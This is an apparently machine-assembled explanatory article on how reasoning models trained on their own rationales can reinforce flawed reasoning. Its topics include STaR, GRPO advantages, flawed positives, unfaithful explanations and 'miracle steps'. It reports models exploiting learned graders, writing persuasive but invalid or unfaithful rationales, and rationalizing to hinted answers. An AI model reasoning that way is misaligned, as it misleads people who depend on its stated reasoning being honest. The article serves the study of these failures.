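# Self-Generated Rationales and the Reinforcement of Wrong Conclusions in Reasoning Model Training

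## What is trained when a model learns from its own reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its rationale or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Paying people to write example rationales is slow and expensive, so reasoning models now learn largely from their own. Developers set up an automatic check, and training reinforces the rationales that pass it. In most systems the check examines only the final answer. A rationale can reach a right answer through a mistaken step, or make a wrong answer look right, and if it passes the check, the model becomes more likely to write something similar. Researchers disagree about how often such mistakes become persistent.

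*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rationale. The problem is to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

### Sampling and reinforcement

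A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different text on each attempt. Each attempt consists of a rationale and an answer, and is called a rollout. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over rollouts. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make some rollouts more probable and others less.

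In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this at scale. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They sampled 16 rollouts for each question, and each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the rollout followed the format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

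Developers commonly make the approved rollouts more probable in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they collect these rollouts and train the model to reproduce them token by token, as it would any other text. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early loop of this kind. Reinforcement learning gives every rollout a number, the reward, and can use the failures as well as the successes. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong rollouts drop out of the basic reinforcement-learning update, just as they do when a developer filters them out before fine-tuning.

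DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same question. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts on the triangle problem end in 30 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm multiplies the update for each token by the advantage of its rollout. *DRACO* (2026) explains in its appendix that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context and a negative one makes it less likely.

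Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage whenever the reward arrives only at the end. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this by showing that nothing in the formula distinguishes one position in the text from another. In a successful rollout, the decisive step, the filler before it and any false statements all get +1.73, while a correct calculation in a failed rollout gets −0.58.

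A mistake that appears in a successful rollout can still become less likely over training, because it also appears in failed rollouts, where the update lowers its probability. The net effect over many samples follows from the policy gradient theorem, from which Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO. Roughly, a step becomes more likely if the policy earns more reward after writing it than it earns on average from the same point. Mistakes that usually spoil the answer will therefore tend to disappear. The mistakes to worry about are those that help the policy earn reward, such as a lucky guess or a false rule that happens to fit the training problems.

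All successful rollouts in a group have the same advantage, so the total credit for an approach also grows with the number of successful rollouts that use it, as *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out. If three of the four successful rollouts share an approach, that approach receives three quarters of the positive credit, even if the fourth contains the better argument.

### Where approval comes from

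GRPO works with rewards from any source. When a model learns from its own reasoning, the reward is based on a known answer, agreement among the model's own answers, or the model's own judgment.

When the correct answer is known, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a key. For computer code, the program runs tests. Guo and colleagues rewarded correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". They avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks because, in their experience, models learn to exploit such graders during long training. A key is harder to exploit, but a correct answer passes no matter how the model reached it. Simple matching programs also reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form. Several systems covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), try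 to fix this problem.

When there is no answer key, developers can sample many rollouts and reward the most common answer, which is called majority-vote reward. The winning answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct because the model itself produced or preferred it. Yang and colleagues warn that such rewards can reinforce mistakes the rollouts share.

The remaining option is to have the model grade its own work, which at least lets the grader check the steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find and fix faults in its own mathematical proofs before submitting them. The stated aim was to overcome the limits of final-answer rewards. But a model may miss the same errors when grading its work that it missed when writing it.

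These sources also differ in how much of a rollout they cover. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards given once, after the last token, from rewards given at the end of each reasoning step. An answer key or a majority vote normally gives an outcome-only reward, which scores just the final answer, but a grader can also give a process reward, which scores the steps.

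### Four kinds of rollout

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be valid or invalid. The table shows all four combinations for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm.

| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | The perimeter is half the product of the legs: ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. |
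| **Wrong answer** | The legs are 9 and 12, so the third side is √(81 + 144) = 15. The perimeter is 9 + 12 + 15 = 36. | The third side is the sum of the legs, 17. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 17 = 34. |

The top-right solution uses the area formula, and in this triangle the area in square centimetres happens to be the same number as the perimeter in centimetres. In the bottom-left solution, the model misreads 5 as 9 and then reasons correctly from the wrong number. A strict grader might count the misreading as an invalid step, so the border between these cells is not always sharp.

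An answer key rewards both solutions in the top row equally. A majority vote rewards the most common answer, so if most rollouts take the third side to be 17, training makes the answer 34 more likely and the correct solution less likely. A model grader rewards whichever of the four solutions it rates acceptable.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a rollout a flawed positive if its answer matches the key and at least one of its steps is logically invalid. This definition includes both false rules and slips. The area formula is a false rule, which a model could apply again to other triangles. Barez and colleagues describe a slip that doesn't affect the answer, in which a model miscalculates the third side as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13 in the final sum.

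Flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through unreliable reasoning, are common even before reinforcement learning starts. Ding and colleagues sampled solutions to a set of mathematics problems from three models and used a fourth, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning. It flagged unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers.

### Validity, faithfulness and persuasiveness

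A rationale is valid if its steps support its conclusion. Readers can judge this from the text without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, the area formula does not support a conclusion about the perimeter.

Faithfulness is about the relation between the text and the computation inside the model. A rationale is faithful if the stated steps reflect what actually produced the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is perfectly valid arithmetic, and it is not how the model arrived at 95. (The model gave it after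 answering, so it is not quite a rationale in the sense above, but the same gap can open between an answer and the steps written before it.)

A rationale can also be faithful but wrong. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for faithfulness, allow a rationale with errors to count as faithful if it truthfully represents flawed reasoning. The solution that ends in 34 would be faithful if the model had added the legs to get the third side. Barez and colleagues likewise do not strictly require the reasoning in a faithful rationale to be correct, since a model can reason incorrectly.

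A rationale is persuasive if a reader or grader accepts it. Many authors call this plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans and distinguishes from faithfulness. In training, the reader is often another model, and models are easy to persuade. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented language models with counterarguments to their own answers. Counterarguments with more reasoning changed more answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct. The most effective prompt was a casually assertive one, with a persuasion rate of 84.5%. The models kept right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so they were still somewhat sensitive to quality.

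A model acting as grader therefore rewards persuasive reasoning, and it favors valid reasoning only as far as it can tell validity from persuasiveness. The training does even less to keep the reasoning faithful, because all three sources of approval are based only on the written output, not on the computation behind it.

### What can become entrenched

Models make mistakes before this training begins, so finding a mistake afterwards does not show that training caused it. An entrenched error is a wrong answer or an invalid way of reasoning that training makes more likely and that more training of the same kind does not remove. The evidence for an entrenched answer differs from the evidence for an entrenched method.

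Entrenchment of a wrong answer can be measured by counting how many rollouts give it before and after training. Suppose that 7 of 16 rollouts on the triangle problem give 34 before training and 15 do afterwards. If the count stays there as training with the same reward continues, the answer is entrenched. Low accuracy alone would not establish this, because the wrong answers might be scattered or might have been just as common at the start. The persistence of a wrong answer would not establish it either, because an error can persist without being reinforced. If all 16 rollouts give 34 and the key lists 30, every reward is the same, every advantage is zero and, as Mishra and colleagues note, the problem contributes nothing to the update. For a wrong answer to become more common, something has to favor it, such as a false pseudo-label, a mistaken grader, an error in the key or a habit carried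 over from other problems.

A bad method is harder to catch when it gives right answers, because accuracy cannot reveal it. For example, half the product of the legs equals the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, or of 6 and 8, but of no other right triangle with whole-number sides. A model trained only on these two triangles could score perfectly with this method. If training entrenched it, the model would then give 6 as the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, when the correct answer is 12.

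To find such a method, researchers have to read the steps of successful rollouts before and after training, or set problems on which the false rule and the correct one give different answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses the first approach. The usual measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* rollouts gets the right answer. The paper's variant, CoT-Pass@K, also requires correct reasoning. The paper argues that training on known answers favors correct reasoning on the training problems, although its theory does not guarantee that the benefit carries over to other problems.

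A result from Ding and colleagues points the other way. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against known answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the proportion of flawed positives among its right answers stayed at around 30%. Flawed positives therefore became more common among all rollouts. They would make up 12% of rollouts at 40% accuracy and 18% at 60% accuracy. This suggests, but does not show, that an invalid method became entrenched, because the figure combines false rules, guesses and harmless slips, and the individual flaws may have changed during training. The figure also depends on a model to identify the flaws, and many of the models Ding and colleagues tested at this task flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. A stronger test would track one invalid method through training on the same problems, then try the model on variants where that method fails.

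## Keeping the rationales that reach the right answer

The simplest way to train a model on its own reasoning is to keep only the rationales that end in the right answer and fine-tune on them. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues turned this into a repeating loop called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards, so their scores are out of date. The loop is still worth studying because it is simple enough to work out how many flawed rationales are kept and what happens to them in later rounds.

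### The STaR loop

STaR starts from a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples that show the model what a rationale looks like. Each round has six steps.

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
2. A program compares each answer with the key and keeps the rollouts that match.
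3. For the questions the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a new rationale. This is rationalization. If the new rationale ends in the hinted answer, the program keeps it.
4. The program deletes the hint, so the training example contains only the question, the rationale and the answer.
5. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales from steps 2 and 3. They go back to the original, instead of continuing with the latest version, to avoid overfitting.
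6. The newly trained model begins the next round at step 1. The loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

Filtering alone teaches the model nothing about the questions it fails, so without step 3 the model stops improving once it stops solving new questions. Rationalization lets it improve further. GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round of training with rationalization raised this to 32%.

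But with the hint, the model no longer has to find the answer, only to write something that leads up to it. Deleting the hint then presents the result "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". If the rationale is a real solution, the model learns from a problem it couldn't solve before, but if it only justifies a known answer, the model learns to write such justifications.

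Neither filter checks the reasoning steps. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that rationales with right answers are better than rationales with wrong ones. That is plausible on average, but how much better they are depends on how easily a model can reach the right answer by luck.

### How many flawed rationales pass the filter

Suppose that a fraction *v* of rollouts reason validly and reach the right answer. The others reason invalidly, and each of them still hits the right answer with probability *g*. The filter keeps all the valid rollouts and the lucky ones, which together make up *v* + (1 − *v*)*g* of the total. The flawed share of what it keeps is therefore

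$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v+(1-v)\,g}$$

Suppose there are 100 rollouts on five-choice questions and *v* = 0.3, so 30 are valid. Blind guessing gets 14 of the other 70 right. The filter therefore keeps 44 rollouts, of which 14, or 32%, are flawed. With two choices, guessing gets 35 of the 70 right and the flawed share rises to 54%. If the answer is a number that a guesser would hit once in a hundred tries, the flawed share is about 2%.

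Models can also beat blind guessing without reasoning well. Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. They noted that simple tricks, such as picking the choice closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right. Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the flawed share in the example from 32% to 41%.

The formula also shows why rising accuracy can mislead. On two-choice questions with *v* = 0.3, accuracy is 65%. Suppose training raises it to 80%. If the model now reasons validly more often, with *v* at 0.6, 25% of the rationales that reach the right answer are flawed. If *v* is still 0.3 and the model has only become better at picking the right choice for bad reasons, 62.5% of them are flawed, even though accuracy is the same.

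The formula is a simplification. Valid reasoning from a misread number can give a wrong answer, and a false rule differs from a guess because it may give the right answer every time on one family of problems and the wrong answer on the next. Still, the formula shows that filtering by answer works badly when there are few choices and the model is weak.

Repeated attempts at a question the model cannot solve make it more likely that a flawed rationale enters the training set. With five answer choices, a single guess has a 20% chance of adding one. With ten independent guesses, the chance of adding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace rationalization with more sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Many more right answers came with incorrect reasoning. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7,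 the resulting models were consistently worse than those from the plain loop without rationalization. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

They also acknowledged that two-choice questions confound the method, because a high chance of guessing correctly produces many poor rationales. They left how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem.

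### Better scores, weak arguments

STaR raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA even though some of the self-written rationales it trained on were flawed. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without rationales, 68.8% with the STaR loop but no rationalization, and 72.5% with rationalization added. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored only slightly higher, at 73.0%.

The contribution of rationalization is less clear. With rationalization, the training set in the final round covered 86.7% of the questions, compared with 69.7% without it, so the extra 3.7 points may come from better reasoning or from seeing more questions with their answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization supplied only 0.5% of the training data, and accuracy rose only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

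The appendix to the STaR paper includes rationales that reach the right answer for bad reasons. In one question, a singer catches his foot on a wire and has "a small what?" The rationale starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and ends with the answer "stumble", which the premise already contains. Another question is about where a dog is barking after a squirrel has run home. The rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree". Zelikman and colleagues describe some of these patterns as rare but give no counts.

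Another fault, called hint short-cutting, appeared when some training examples included hints. In one question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the official answer is "train station". The model argued that people wait for flights at airports but then answered "train station". It had learned that the hinted answer was always right, so its reasoning no longer had to support the answer.

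They also printed a random sample of rationalizations from the model before any fine-tuning. In one, the model wrote that a town's courthouse is likely to be in the center of town because a state has its capital in the capital city. The researchers thought some of the rationalizations looked more like template-matching than reasoning, although overall they were about as good as the rationales the model wrote without hints. They warned that the loop amplifies any bias that helps with a dataset's answers, and that rationalization can produce biased answers the model would not have reached by itself.

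The only direct evidence on the quality of the rationales came from a human ranking. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and showed ten of them to each of 20 crowdworkers. For each question, the workers ranked the model's explanation from before training, its explanation from after training, and one written by a human. They were 30% more likely to rank the explanation from after training above the one from before, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one.

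The ranking measured persuasiveness. The instructions told the workers to treat the given answer as correct, even if another was more reasonable or the explanation's wording supported a different one, and to rank the explanations by how well they justified it. Nobody marked steps as valid or invalid, so the least bad of three bad explanations still came first. In one explanation, the trained model wrote that murder induces fear because people who feel fear are likely to want to avoid committing murder. The human explanations were also weak. The one for why fungus grows in caves was "Rivers flow trough valleys", a sentence that appears more than 400 times in part of the dataset it came from. Zelikman and colleagues took the workers' preference for the model's explanations over the human ones as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people. The trained model in this comparison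 had also learned without rationalization, so the ranking provides no evidence about rationales written from a hint.

### Keeping only certified rationales

If flawed rationales hold STaR back on two-choice questions, removing them should help. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tested this on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some assumptions, often about invented things ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and asks whether a statement follows from them. Working out the answer takes one to five inferences, but a random guess is right half the time.

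LogicGuide is a tool that checks a model's inferences as it writes. The model first translates the assumptions into formal logic. Whenever it is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover computes every statement that follows in one step, and LogicGuide restricts the model's next words to that list. The model picks one and then restates it in English. The rationale therefore can't contain an invalid formal inference, although the model can still stop partway and guess the answer.

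The researchers ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, using 200 puzzles and testing on others. They compared three versions of the loop:

| Training data | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Unguided rationales with right answers | No meaningful gain |
| LogicGuide rationales with right answers | From 72% to 80% after one round |
| LogicGuide rationales with certified right answers | Up to 86% |

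The comparison with the unguided loop mixes two effects, because LogicGuide changes both how the model reasons and what it learns from. The last two rows isolate the filter's effect better. Both models used LogicGuide, but only one model's training data included answers that the model had guessed after a few sound steps. Leaving those out raised the score by up to 6 points, which is a modest difference from a small experiment but in the direction the formula predicts.

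A certificate covers only the inferences, so a model that translates an assumption wrongly can still reason perfectly from the wrong premises. In the team's tests of the tool without training, a guided model formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because it had dropped a negation. More often, a bad translation left the model unable to conclude anything. The larger obstacle is that few everyday questions translate into formal logic.

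Uncertified rationales can also help. In a second experiment, Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned the stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on reading and reasoning questions from real exams. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% when the training solutions were unguided, and to 65% when the model had written them with LogicGuide.

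### Whether repetition removes bad steps

The formula describes a single pass through the filter. STaR makes many passes, and each might leave fewer flawed rationales than the last. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL-STaR* that this happens under certain conditions.

The theory's smallest example has two questions, two possible answers and one intermediate step between them, which can also take two forms. Each question has one correct path. Suppose the model chooses correctly 60% of the time at each of the two stages. It reaches the right answer with probability 0.36 by choosing correctly twice, and with probability 0.16 by making two mistakes that cancel. So 31% of the rationales that pass the filter are flawed. The theory assumes that retraining makes the model match the kept rationales exactly, which raises its accuracy at each stage to 69%. The flawed share falls to 16% in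 the next round, then 4%, then 0.2%.

Training eliminates mistakes here because a rationale with a wrong step reaches the right answer only if another wrong step cancels it, and the model takes wrong steps less often than right ones. Chang and colleagues extended the proof to any number of steps and options, provided the model starts out better than chance at every step, or at all but one. If it starts at chance on two steps, the theory predicts no progress. In experiments with GPT-2, accuracy in that case never came close to perfect, although the model did improve on the other steps.

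The proof leaves out rationalization. It also depends on a Markov assumption, that the model writes each step using only the one before. Real language models can also use the question, and Chang and colleagues show that the result then no longer holds. In the kept rationales, each question always comes with its right answer, whatever the intermediate step was. A model that can use the question while writing the answer therefore learns to give the right answer even after a bad step. From then on every rationale passes the filter, and the bad steps stay in the training data permanently. With the starting numbers above, the model would score 100% on the training questions while 31% of its rationales remained flawed.

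This is the purest case of an entrenched error, and researchers disagree about how closely real models resemble it. Chang and colleagues argue that in practice the next step depends mostly on the last few, so real models come close to satisfying the assumption. Their experiments cannot show whether this is true, because they limited the models' input to the previous step. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against their view, finding that reinforcement learning on known answers made a model's answers depend less on its rationales in 19 of 40 tasks.

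A second line of theory asks what the loop is trying to maximize. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the rationale as a latent variable, meaning something that the training data do not record. For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, their method, TRICE, tries to maximize the total probability of reaching *y* through any rationale *z*:

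$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

Training needs samples of the rationales the model would write, given that the answer is right. If the last line of a rationale determines its answer, these are the model's ordinary rationales with those that reach wrong answers removed. If a valid rationale and a flawed one both reach the right answer, and the flawed one was half as common before filtering, it is still half as common afterward. So even a perfect version of the method doesn't favor valid rationales over flawed ones that reach the right answer to the same question. It can favor valid reasoning only across questions, if valid reasoning succeeds on more of them.

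TRICE keeps one rationale per question in memory and may start with one written from a hint. At each step, the model tries the question again without the hint. If the new answer is right, the new rationale replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old one stays. Hinted rationales serve as a fallback until the model reaches the right answer without a hint.

This design avoids a problem that Phan and colleagues found in STaR, which trains many times on the same set of rationales before generating new ones. On 19 of 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, the model reproduced its training rationales almost exactly. Greedy decoding then generates the same rationales in the next round, including any flawed ones. Restarting from the original model, as STaR does, would not break the cycle, because the old rationales are used as training data again. The steady removal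 of flawed rationales that Chang and colleagues proved possible requires new attempts in each round.

TRICE also puts more weight on hard questions. STaR scales its update for each question by the model's chance of solving it, so training can effectively ignore the hardest ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for STaR, and found rationales that led to the right answer for 98.8% of the training questions, compared with 91.6% for STaR. The paper calls these rationales "valid", meaning only that their answers match the key.

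Covering the hard questions has a drawback that these figures do not reflect. If the model can reason validly through a five-choice question only 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, 79% of its right answers come from flawed rationales. Giving hard questions extra weight therefore favors the rationales most likely to be wrong. Phan and colleagues saw right answers reached for wrong reasons and reported that these did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks, but they did not formally evaluate the reasoning.

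### Rewarding a rationale for making the answer likely

All these filters need a program that can check whether an answer is right, which is difficult when the answer is a sentence or a proof. Several recent methods avoid this check by using the model's own probabilities. The model writes a rationale from the question alone, a program appends the reference answer to it, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer.

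In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) reward a rationale roughly by how much it raises the average probability the model gives to the tokens in the reference answer, compared with using no rationale. Across seven benchmarks, this training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 40.9 to 53.6, slightly above the 52.6 it reached with a rule-based answer checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes a variant that awards partial credit based on how probable the reference answer is given the model's own answer. According to *DARL* (2026), such methods rest on the assumption that capable models produce "consistent and self-evaluable outputs".

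A rationale can give the correct answer a high probability without being valid. Suppose the model gives the correct perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle, 30, a probability of 0.2 before it reasons. A proper derivation raises this to 0.95, a gain of 0.75. The false rule that the perimeter is half the product of the legs also gives 30, so it could produce the same gain. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward equal to the plain probability of the whole reference answer is the same, on average, as the reward from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. This reward therefore favors flawed rationales that reach the right answer as much as answer checking does.

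Rewarding the logarithm of the right answer's probability, instead of the probability itself, changes the incentives. A model may have no idea which of five choices is right. It can write a noncommittal rationale that leaves each choice at 0.2, or it can argue for one at random, raising that choice to 0.96 and leaving 0.01 for each of the others. The average probability of the right answer is 0.2 either way, so the plain reward is the same on average. The average logarithm is −1.6 for the noncommittal rationale and −3.7 for the arbitrary argument, so a log reward discourages bluffing, unlike grading against an answer key. It does not protect against a false rule that reliably fits the training problems.

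Updating on the log reward reinforces rationales that made the reference answer likely, but it also has the side effect of training the model directly to produce that answer after whatever rationale it wrote. As in the example without the Markov assumption, the model can learn the answer without needing the steps. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematical proofs this way, its rationales shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and it predicted the reference proofs no better than a model trained without rationales. On problems with short answers, the rationales shrank at first but then recovered. The researchers have no complete explanation, but they found that shorter rationales went with higher log-probabilities at the start of training, and that forcing the model to keep writing long ones hurt its performance.

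None of this is rationalization in the strict sense, because the model writes without seeing the answer and has to know or guess it before it can argue for it. Rationalization is more likely when the model does see the answer, as Phan and colleagues found when they tried training a separate model to write rationales given the answer as a hint. They had hoped it would reason backward from the answer, but it wrote nearly what a model without the hint would have written, including the mistakes, and added the right answer at the end. In one run, the two models' text differed by only 0.61 nats (a unit of information) up to the final answer, and by 42.5 nats from there on.

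Training can keep the benefit of a hint by showing the model part of a worked solution instead of the bare answer. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) describes a method in which the model continues from the opening of a correct reference solution. If the continuation fails, training falls back on the reference itself, so the model never has to invent a justification for an answer it could not reach. But this method requires a full solution for every question, which STaR was designed to avoid, and a continuation with bad reasoning still passes if it reaches the right answer.

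## Reinforcement learning against known answers

Unlike STaR, GRPO also learns from failures, so a reasoning method that often gives wrong answers becomes less likely each time it fails. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to remove bad reasoning. Some find that, at the end of training, many right answers still rest on invalid steps. Others use a proof and experiments to argue that rewarding right answers makes valid reasoning more common, even though nobody checks the steps.

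### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the perimeter of the triangle with legs of 5 and 12. In three attempts, it finds the third side correctly and answers 30. In two, it uses the area formula and also answers 30. In the other three, it adds the legs to get a third side of 17 and answers 34. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

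| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer 30 | 3 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Area formula, answer 30 | 2 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Third side of 17, answer 34 | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |

The solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning get the same advantage as the valid solutions and receive 40% of the positive credit. Some developers give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

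The five invalid rollouts still have a negative average advantage, −0.46, because three of them failed. If all five came from one habit, such as guessing, training would weaken that habit. Here they come from two different rules, so training discourages adding the legs and encourages the area formula. Much of the disagreement is about which case is more typical of real models.

### Flawed positives during training

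In the training run described earlier, the share of right answers that were flawed positives stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. Ding and colleagues had some reason to expect a decline. Before the run, they had sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. If training simply turned hard problems into easy ones, flawed positives should have become rarer. Ding and colleagues attribute the lack of decline to the equal rewards.

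Ding and colleagues also found that flawed positives, right answers reached through faulty reasoning, help early in training. In a trial run, they used a second model to check the reasoning behind right answers and gave flawed positives the same negative reward as wrong answers. The trained model did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) than one rewarded for answers alone, but it improved more slowly at first. A weak model produces few fully valid solutions, so punishing the flawed ones removes much of what it could learn from. Ding and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that takes effect as the model improves.

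Some of the 30% may be harmless, because a strict judge could flag a rollout in which the model makes a mistake and then fixes it, as reasoning models often do. Ding and colleagues suggest that a right answer could count as flawed if it depends heavily on long self-correction.

*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in a model that answers questions about images. It identified 20,600 flawed positives among about 230,000 rollouts from one pass through the training data, or 8.9% of all rollouts and roughly 15% of those with right answers. The figure is probably low, because two models had to agree that a rollout was flawed, and because the training withheld reward from the flawed positives it detected. People who checked 1,000 rollouts flagged in the same way confirmed errors in 95.8%. In one, the model had to count the horses in a picture. It missed a horse on the far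 left, described another that did not exist, and correctly answered four.

To measure the harm, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50,000 rollouts with right answers, varying the share of flawed positives from 0% to 30%. Between the lowest and highest shares, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on We-Math and from 78.6% to 77.0% on MathVista, two tests of mathematical reasoning with images. Accuracy on a test of perceiving fine detail barely changed. The losses are small, but tests scored by final answer cannot show whether the model also learned to reach right answers by worse reasoning.

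### Miracle steps

A single percentage for flawed positives combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. Four annotators then studied its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the flaws in those with right answers into six kinds.

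| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
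| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Of the 131 flaws, 49 are either missing checks for division by zero, which a teacher might forgive, or irrelevant sign errors, which are slips. Cancelling the 6s, by contrast, is a false rule that will fail on almost any other fraction.

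One solution can contain several kinds of flaw. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions *f* and *g* that satisfies a certain equation for all positive integers. It tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the right pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without explaining where it came from. It checked only the case *n* = 1 before it claimed that the pair works in general. Its argument that no other solution exists contained a calculation error, which didn't affect the answer.

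Mang and colleagues suspected that in miracle steps the model recalls the answer instead of deriving it. To test this, they made the model give a final answer with no reasoning, and used beam search to collect its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw. Across the four benchmarks, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%.

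They concluded that the model had probably memorized many answers during its original training, but noted that the evidence is only a correlation. Two other explanations did not fit. The competition problems were not easy, since the model solved less than 20% of them in one attempt even with reasoning. Blind guessing could not explain the result either, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

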